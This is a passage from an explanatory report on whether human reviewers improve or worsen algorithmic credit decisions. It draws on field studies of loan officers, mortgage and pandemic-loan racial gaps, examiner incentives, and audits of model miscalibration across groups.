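| Family members would support the borrower | 12.7% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +370 |
| Comment discusses the business's prospects | 14.1% | +220 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
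| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Employee who prepared the application is in a remote area | 12.6% | −600 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Officer approved the loan near a public holiday | 5.0% | −380 |
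| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 25.6% | −230 |

The explanations of lawsuits and cash flow most closely resemble the hospital bill of the applicant who scored 652. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. A model's data can include the growth in debt but may not show that the spending has ended. The gains from such information are financially meaningful for a lender, though smaller than the losses associated with hometown ties or pressure to approve loans.

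Chen and colleagues attribute the hometown result to favouritism. A shared hometown could also have helped an officer learn more about the borrower, but then the officer's contribution should have been higher. The company itself created some of the pressure to approve loans by putting a large screen in the meeting room that showed officers their colleagues' progress.

The evidence that officers disliked algorithms is weaker. One officer told the researchers that, after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model". The researchers also treated requests for information the AI had already processed, such as financial statements, as a sign of algorithm aversion. But under Colorado's act, a conscientious reviewer would be expected to look at this kind of primary evidence, and officers may have asked for it because the case already looked doubtful. The result was also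 no longer statistically significant once the researchers considered all the circumstances together. The large negative figure for borrowers with other loans shows that officers did worse on these cases, but not that algorithm aversion was the cause.

### Changing what officers are rewarded for

On July 1, 2024, the company began evaluating its loan officers on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of loans from the previous 12 months, with equal weight on each. Before then, it had no formal evaluation policy and did not explicitly consider loan quality.

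In the second half of the year, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains than in the first half. Hometown ties and remote locations no longer significantly reduced the officers' contribution. Officers who cared more about defaults may have asked better questions and done fewer favours.

In the second half of the year, officers who were behind their colleagues did even worse relative to the AI than in the first half, as did those who had asked for information it had already processed. The effects of peak hours and holidays became significant only after the change. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI when defaults affected their pay, and that the extra care tired them. A bank that holds reviewers responsible for bad loans may therefore also need to give them fewer files.

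At about the same time, the company separated its loan department from the department that finds customers, and no officers stayed on the old policy as a comparison group. Either change, or something else that happened in 2024, could explain the results. A lender could get a firmer answer by introducing a new pay rule for a random half of its officers and comparing the two groups.

### What the profit estimate assumes

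The average gain of 0.209% is less reliable than it looks because nobody observed how the loans would have performed on the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues estimated the AI's profit by assuming that each borrower would have repaid or defaulted just as they did on the officer's terms. In the commentary *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu (2026) calls this the most troubling assumption in Chen and colleagues' paper.

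Suppose an officer lends 200,000 yuan where the AI recommended 100,000. If the larger payments push the borrower into default, the calculation counts her as defaulting on the smaller loan too, and so understates the harm the officer did. If she repays, the larger loan normally earns more interest, which the calculation credits to the officer's good judgement. The officers lent more than the AI recommended on average, and the difference in loan size was the main source of the difference in profit. Much of the average gain could simply reflect larger loans in a year when few borrowers caused losses.

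The researchers repeated their analysis on loans that were unlikely to default and found that officers did better or worse in similar circumstances. This makes the patterns more credible, but it cannot show whether officers were right to approve the riskiest borrowers. Liu suggests estimating how the chance of a late payment changes with the loan's amount, rate and term, then using the estimate to predict what would have happened on the AI's terms.

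The lender also had unusually strong means of collecting debts. If a borrower did not pay, its staff could contact relatives and business associates to apply social pressure, and the borrower could not declare personal bankruptcy, which China does not allow. The company generally recovered at least the principal. Approving someone the AI would refuse is riskier for an American bank, because its borrowers can declare bankruptcy.

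The data also contain only approved loans. Privacy rules prevent the company from keeping information about rejected applications, so there is no evidence about whether it was right to reject them. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison between officers and the AI, because the two agreed on nearly all the rejections. Liu accepts this for the average but not for the effect of soft information. An officer may approve a loan after hearing that the family will help, or refuse it after hearing that they will not, and refused loans never enter the data. Liu says the problem is small if officers rejected fewer than 5% of the applications that the AI would have approved, but that 20% to 30% would call for much more caution.

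### Managers whose changes a model can predict

Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the model lacks. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined how managers at a large US bank changed the risk ratings of business borrowers. A scorecard gave each borrower a preliminary rating from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), and a manager then set the final one. The data cover 37,449 ratings of 4,414 customers from 2010 to 2018.

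Managers changed ratings often, and some changes were large, such as a rise from 7 to 13. More changes raised the estimated risk than lowered it, and most were to the ratings of borrowers in the middle of the scale. Yet fairly simple machine learning models could reproduce the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy. These models relied mainly on the borrower's finances and less on recorded opinions about qualities such as the borrower's management.

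This suggests that the managers mostly followed regular patterns based on information the bank had already stored. If so, the bank could build many of their adjustments into the scorecard and save the managers' time for other cases. However, customers averaged more than eight ratings each, so some of the models' accuracy may come from learning how managers treated the same firm at other times. The few ratings the models got wrong could reflect careless mistakes by managers, or something important that a manager knew but nobody had recorded.

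A model can copy managers accurately even when the managers are wrong. For example, a model that raises every restaurant's risk rating could perfectly match a manager who is prejudiced against restaurants. Harding and Vasconcelos deliberately ignored whether borrowers defaulted, because the data included only 359 defaults and the bank often renegotiated loans before they failed. The researchers also found that individual managers adjusted ratings differently. A bank that trained a new model on their choices would preserve their habits, as the Massachusetts attorney general alleged Earnest did.

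Other studies of loan files have compared officers' judgements with repayment. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, separated small-business loan officers' decisions into one part based on recorded facts and another based on soft information. A machine learning model used the recorded facts much better than the officers did. Chen and colleagues, citing a later version of Liu's study, report that officers used fewer facts, combined them in simpler ways and gave more weight to the most noticeable ones.

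An older study, *Can Loan Officers Outperform Computers* (Wang, 2014), was more favorable to officers. It used data on about 32,000 borrowers from a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans to households and small businesses between 2010 and 2013. The officers saw the whole file, including references, notes and photographs, and Wang compared their decisions with lending based only on hard information such as income and credit scores. Wang concluded that officers were valuable despite their biases and worked best alongside automated models. A lender today can give its model far more data than those officers had, so the result is weak evidence of how much officers would add now.

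### Changing the inputs instead of the decision

An officer who wants the model to approve an application may be able to change the information it receives instead of overriding it. The applicant who scored 652 would fail her bank's income rule if the bank estimated her card payment at 2.5% of the balance, but pass at 1.5%. If officers could choose the estimate, one short of his monthly target could try 2.5%, see the refusal and then enter 1.5%.

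The bank's records would then show that the application passed its rules, and no override. The low-side override rate that examiners calculate could stay at zero even if officers decided many of the cases. The application would also look safer than it was, and the false inputs could distort any new model the bank later trained on these records.

Staff at the US bank had this kind of influence. Harding and Vasconcelos explain that managers could change figures on a company's balance sheet before the scorecard calculated a rating, for example by substituting the bank's own valuation of the company's property. Some changes would have been sensible corrections, but the data did not show any of the changes, so nobody can tell the corrections from attempts to get a better rating.

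Incentives affect which of the two is more likely. At the bank, loan officers found customers and separate managers rated those customers. The bank judged the officers by how many deals they made and the managers by how much risk they took. This gave managers less reason to inflate a rating, although an officer who supplied the facts may still have wanted to make a customer look safe.

At the Chinese lender, too, separate employees prepared the applications and could hide unfavourable information, so the company expected its loan officers to visit and monitor them. The officers contributed less on applications from remote provinces, which is consistent with weaker monitoring there, since the journeys take longer. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not observe anyone falsifying an application.

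Cutoffs can make the temptation stronger. The online appendix to *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Shams and Nguyen) describes how car lenders sort borrowers into pricing tiers. A borrower who just misses the best tier has to pay more than one who can get its low rate, so an underwriter trying to win an auction has a reason to fit that borrower into the better tier.

Reviewers need to be able to correct errors, such as a car loan in the applicant's file that belongs to someone else, so a bank could not solve this by banning changes. It could keep the original value of every input, record who changed it and require evidence for the change. It could also check whether applications that passed after a change default more often than similar ones that passed the first time. An unusually large number of applications just above the cutoff would be another warning sign.

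### From these lenders to consumer credit

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only between the options that were randomised. The car loan experiment compared underwriters with an algorithm, and the trade credit experiment compared more discretion with less. The Chinese lender assigned applications to officers at random, but in 2024 every application went to an officer, so there was no AI-only group that year. The loans that its AI decided alone date from before the company began to seek a wider range of borrowers, so they are a poor comparison.

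The company could create a better comparison by letting the AI make the final decision on a random 5% of current applications. To learn whether officers increase its profit, it should then compare the two groups' profit per application rather than per loan. A refused applicant brings in nothing under either system, so the company would not have to guess whether she would have repaid. To learn how many good applicants the AI wrongly refused, it would still have to lend to some of the applicants the AI turned down.

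None of these experiments tested review at the applicant's request, which Colorado and the EU's consumer credit directive provide for. Since applicants with a good case are more likely to ask, reviewers might correct more mistakes than the studies suggest. A lender could test this by properly reviewing every applicant who asks, but randomly varying whether the reviewer sees the original score first.

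The small-business loans were also larger and took more staff time than most consumer loans. If an officer's judgement added 0.209% to the value of a $10,000 personal loan, the bank would gain about $21. An analyst who costs €400 for an eight-hour day costs €25 for each half-hour interview, excluding paperwork. The bank could still profit from interviews if it chose cases where the officer was likely to add more than average.

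Consumer files also tend to contain different information from business files. Costello and colleagues found that discretion helped only with firms that had almost no public information. An employee with a steady salary and ten years of loan payments is easier for a model to assess than a private company with no public accounts. A recent immigrant with an empty credit file may be more like that company, so a reviewer could improve more on the model's assessment, but might or might not treat immigrants fairly.

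Soft information may also become harder to use as more applicants write with the help of language models. In another experiment that Lu describes in his research summary, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model from 0% to 75%. At 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without an increase in defaults. At 60% to 75%, the applications became too similar for evaluators to learn much from them. The evaluators made less effort and became more cautious, and one kind of error increased while the other did not fall. Under those conditions, the insurer's paperwork would help the applicant with the hospital bill more than a well-written letter would.

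## Lending records on whether human discretion adds or removes bias

The field studies of loan officers mainly measured profit and defaults, so they provide little evidence on which groups gained or lost from the officers' judgement. Lending records cover enough people to compare groups. Some show that staff with discretion treated certain groups worse than the recorded facts can explain, although the effect now looks small in US mortgages. Other records show that a model's predictions can be wrong for a whole group of borrowers.

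### Mortgages: an underwriter behind the recommendation

Most American mortgage applications are already assessed by both software and a person. The lender enters the application into a system run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, the government-backed bodies that support most mortgages. The system recommends for or against the loan without using race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. The lender's underwriter then decides. She might overlook a past credit problem if the applicant explains it well, or refuse a recommended loan because she cannot verify the applicant's income.

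Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared lenders' decisions with algorithmic recommendations, using confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often lenders refused each minority group than white applicants.

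| Applicants compared | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also similar in credit score, debts, income, loan and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The recommendations account for slightly more than half of the gap between Black and white applicants, and other recorded facts account for about a quarter. The remaining 2 percentage points might come from how lenders used their discretion. Alicia Munnell and colleagues' 1996 study of Boston mortgages, the usual benchmark, found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues think lenders now comply better with fair lending law.

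Lenders' overrides favoured white applicants in both refusals and approvals. The published rates imply that lenders refused about 11% of the Black applicants whom the system had recommended, and about 6% of the white ones. They approved roughly 40% of the Black applicants whom the system had recommended against, and 50% of the white ones, though rounding makes the 50% figure uncertain. Differences in the applicants' finances explain some of these gaps, but Bhutta and colleagues still found gaps in both refusals and approvals after allowing for the recorded facts about applicants.

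Yet if lenders had followed every recommendation, the overall gap would hardly have narrowed. They would have refused about 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. More applicants of both races would have received loans, including some whose income the underwriter could not verify.

### What the last two points might be

An underwriter sees facts that the researchers did not, such as the applicant's savings or time in her current job. Suppose a lender requires six months of savings and the automated system does not. If Black applicants are less likely to have that much than white applicants with the same credit score, the lender will refuse them more often, even if it applies the rule to everyone.

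Bhutta and colleagues tested this explanation on the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness using only its white applicants, so that bias against minorities could not affect the measure, and compared it with the lender's unexplained gap. For Black applicants, the gap was 0.7 points among the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points among the strictest third. In a smaller group of lenders with repayment data, borrowers from the stricter lenders fell behind on payments less often, which suggests that the extra rules picked up real risk.

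Hidden facts are therefore a good explanation for part of the gap. They may not explain all of it, because a lender that refuses more people may also give its underwriters more room to act on prejudice. A rule that applies to everyone can still do needless harm, and Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that stricter rules may not be entirely justified when the government takes most of the credit risk.

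Staff also influence an application before anyone decides on it. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or unverified information, especially for Asian and Hispanic applicants. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were far more likely than similar white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. If staff give some applicants less help with the forms, a reviewer who later checks the refusal can see that the file is incomplete but can't see that the applicant got less help.

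More automation did not reduce the gap. For Black applicants, it was 3.9 points at fintech lenders, which automate more of the process, and 2.0 at other lenders. Robert Bartlett and colleagues had earlier found that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. The researchers calculated that discrimination by loan officers led to the rejection of at least 740,000 minority applicants between 2009 and 2015.

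Bhutta and colleagues object that these estimates did not control for credit scores. In their data, Black applicants' scores were about 40 points lower on average than white applicants'. The objection casts serious doubt on the size of the estimated gap, but it does not explain why the same method found no gap at algorithmic lenders. Perhaps credit scores differed less by race among those lenders' applicants.

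### Pandemic loans: automation without credit risk

Human discretion seems to have mattered more in the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders made federally backed loans to small American businesses during the Covid pandemic. Lenders chose which firms to serve but had virtually no money at risk. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues pointed out in *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit* (2021) that a bank could therefore hardly cite hidden credit risk as its reason for passing over a Black-owned firm.

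Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found in the final version of *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024) that Black-owned firms got Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021) reports that these firms were least likely to get the loans from small and mid-sized banks, where staff judgement had the most influence.

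Firms choose where to apply, so comparing fintech lenders with banks cannot show whether human discretion adds or removes bias. Stronger evidence comes from traditional banks, whose lending to Black-owned firms increased after they automated their loan processing. Howell and colleagues report that differences in how firms applied, existing bank relationships, firm performance and fraud rates cannot fully explain the results.

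Howell and colleagues identify three ways automation helped: it made smaller loans possible, extended banks' geographic reach and removed human bias from decisions. The first two would matter even if no employee were prejudiced. Suppose processing an application by hand costs a bank $500 and a small loan earns it $400. The bank then has a reason to turn away small firms, and if Black-owned firms tend to be smaller, it will turn them away more often.

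A law that required a person to check every application could bring back both the cost of human review and the opportunity for bias. Reviewing only refusals would do less harm, because approvals could still be automatic.

Regulatory scrutiny may explain why the results for mortgages and pandemic loans differ. Bhutta and colleagues note that regulators may watch mortgage lending unusually closely, and that the records used in their study exist because of efforts to fight discrimination. They warn that open discrimination could become more common if enforcement weakened.

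### A British lender that rewarded the wrong result

Staff can also be unfair to a group without disliking it. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) tested whether loan examiners at a high-cost British lender held every group to the same standard. The examiners made on-the-spot decisions from standard credit information and limited contact with the applicant. They could approve or refuse a loan but could not change its terms.

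Dobbie and colleagues tested for bias against immigrants by looking at borderline applicants. If borderline immigrants turn out to be more profitable than borderline natives, examiners held the immigrants to a stricter standard. Average results can't show this because they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. Suppose an examiner approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 3%, and most in another have a risk of 8%, the groups' default rates will differ.

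The lender's rotation system assigned first-time applicants almost at random to examiners of the same nationality, so some applicants got a lenient examiner by luck. This made it possible to find the borderline cases. Suppose a lenient examiner approves 80 of every 100 applicants and a strict one approves 70. The extra ten are borderline, and the lender can see how they repay. This comparison addresses the problem of missing repayment records for refused applicants, but only for people whom at least one examiner would approve.

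Borderline immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in long-term profit than borderline native applicants, nearly four times as much. Borderline older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. Profit did not differ significantly between men and women.

Dobbie and colleagues trace the bias to how the lender evaluated its examiners. It judged them on short-term results, including whether the first loan defaulted, rather than on how much money a customer would eventually bring in. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same long-term value. When they repeated the test with the short-term measure, Dobbie and colleagues found no bias. If prejudice had been the cause, borderline immigrant applicants should have done better than other borderline applicants on that measure too.

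A second examiner with the same incentives would probably have agreed with these decisions. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that replacing the examiners with a machine learning rule that predicted long-term profit would have eliminated the bias and raised profit per applicant by more than 21%. But a model designed to minimise early default would probably have reproduced the bias, because the examiners' decisions closely resembled those of such a rule. FICO scores have a similar purpose, since they predict risk only over the next two years.

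Some of the immigrants whom the examiners refused may have been better off without an expensive loan, even if lending to them would have raised the lender's profit.

### What a model takes over from its evaluators

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, studied how much bias passes from people to a model. Their data came from an Asian microlender that received 311,200 applications between January 2015 and September 2017 for loans averaging about $450. Employees assessed every application without help from a model and approved about 44%.

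These evaluators favoured women. Among people who would have repaid, the approval rate was 9.7 percentage points higher for women than for men. Hu and colleagues could estimate this because the company had approved every applicant for one month.

Part of the gap came from a belief that men were worse credit risks, which mattered less once evaluators had seen how a returning customer repaid. The rest came from a preference for women that persisted regardless of the customer's repayment record.

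Hu and colleagues then trained a machine learning model on the repayment records of approved borrowers. They simulated which loans the evaluators would have approved without one or both biases, and trained the model again on those loans. The table shows the gap in approval rates between women and men who would have repaid, in percentage points.

| Bias among the evaluators | Evaluators' gap | Model's gap |
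|---|---|---|
| Belief and preference | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Belief only | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Preference only | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Neither | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The model trained on the real decisions had a smaller gap than the evaluators did, and its expected profit was about 11% higher. One possible reason for the smaller gap is that men had to look safer than women to get a loan. The men in the training data would then have repaid better than men in general, so the model would have predicted better repayment for men. This can happen only when a model is trained on repayment rather than on past approvals.

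With the evaluators' bias removed, the model would still have favoured women by 5.6 points, more than unbiased evaluators would have. Women at this lender generally repaid better, and the model may have given too much weight to that pattern.

Hu and colleagues suggest that lenders train evaluators to eliminate their bias, then use them for new applicants and the model for returning ones. Without bias, the evaluators' gap among new applicants would be 2.0 points, compared with 4.0 for the model. But with their existing bias, the evaluators' gap among new applicants was 12.3 points, and the gap for the model that learned from their decisions was 6.9. The plan therefore depends on effective training, and the company had never trained its evaluators to avoid gender bias. The evaluators' figures also come from a statistical simulation of their behaviour, so real staff might respond differently.

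### A model that misjudges whole groups

A model can treat groups unequally even when no employee is involved in its decisions. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced all of them. The platform had no record of borrowers' race or sex, so it estimated race from surname and location, and sex from first name.

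If a lender prices risk accurately, its loans should be about equally profitable in every group. At this platform, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Relative to their risk, women were therefore paying more than men, and Black borrowers were paying less than white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The amounts are small. On a typical $9,400 loan, the difference between women and men is very roughly $40 a year.

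Coots and colleagues checked other explanations for the gaps in profitability. The platform sought higher returns on riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so this policy should have made their loans slightly more profitable, not less. Differences in how borrowers shopped around did not seem to explain the gaps either.

The likely cause was miscalibration, a mismatch between the default rate a model predicts for a group and the group's actual rate. The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same data. It clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Their model is only a stand-in for the platform's score, but the platform's interest rates showed a similar pattern. Among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers,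 and women less often than men.

The researchers could correct these errors by adding race and gender to their model, but a lender may not lawfully do this. The correction would make the model more accurate, but it would not help every disadvantaged group. It would raise women's approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points, but lower Black applicants' approval rate by about 3 percentage points and raise Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points.

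Coots and colleagues think the findings probably extend to other lenders, since other researchers have found similar errors in credit scores, but the size and direction of the errors may vary. Their test covers only the price of loans the platform made, so a lender that refused Black applicants at random and charged the rest a fair rate would pass it.

### Why single files hide the error

Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 women a 12% chance of default when their true chance is 10%. A reviewer who opens one woman's file sees a steady job, a card balance and the 12% estimate, but nothing that makes 10% look more accurate. Whether she later repays or defaults, the outcome is consistent with both figures.

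A reviewer with 50 files would learn little, since they would expect six defaults and might see five. An auditor with all 2,000 repayment records would expect 240 defaults and find about 200, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

The reviewer would have even less evidence under a law like Virginia's failed bill, because she would see only refusals, which leave no repayment records. If she reviewed approvals of three-year loans, she might wait three years for the full repayment results. She would also need to know which borrowers were women.

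Even if the bank told her about the error, she could not lawfully correct it by taking two points off every woman's estimated risk. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also suggested that knowing about a bias may not be enough to correct it.

A reviewer could still supply facts that the model lacks. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with similar finances may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short, though they stress that this is only one possible explanation. At the lender in Zhejiang, officers did better than average when they learned that relatives would support the borrower. A reviewer who asked about family support might judge individual applicants more accurately, but would also favour people with better-off relatives.

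A regulator could carry out an audit like the one by Coots and colleagues without seeing the lender's formula, because the audit needs only the borrowers' likely groups and a record of the money lent and repaid. Illinois's rule on discriminatory effects gives lenders a reason to do such audits themselves. Maryland's 10% sample would not reveal miscalibration, because reviewers would judge the decisions by their own opinion rather than by repayment. The bill's quarterly bias audits might reveal it if the auditors looked at repayment.

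### Testing a mandate

None of these studies tests a law that requires human review. Mortgage lenders already used underwriters, and the pandemic study covered banks that took staff out of the process. In Britain and Asia, the examiners and evaluators made the original decisions instead of checking a model's.

A mandate could also change lenders' behaviour in ways that do not appear in these records. If every refusal requires a review, a lender might approve more borderline applicants to save staff time, or advertise less to people it expects to refuse. Either change could affect some groups more than others before any review takes place.

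From 2027, Colorado's act will let researchers compare refusals there with refusals in states that have no such rule. But the act also introduces notices and a right to correct data, so the reviewers might account for little of any change.

The effect may also be too small to detect in overall refusal rates. Suppose lenders refuse 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, as in the mortgage data, and reviewers reverse 1% of the refusals in each group. The gap would shrink by 0.1 percentage points, a twentieth of the gap left unexplained in Bhutta and colleagues' study of nearly 9 million applications. To measure the effect, researchers would need records of the reviews themselves, including who asked for one, what the reviewer saw, which decisions changed and whether those borrowers repaid.
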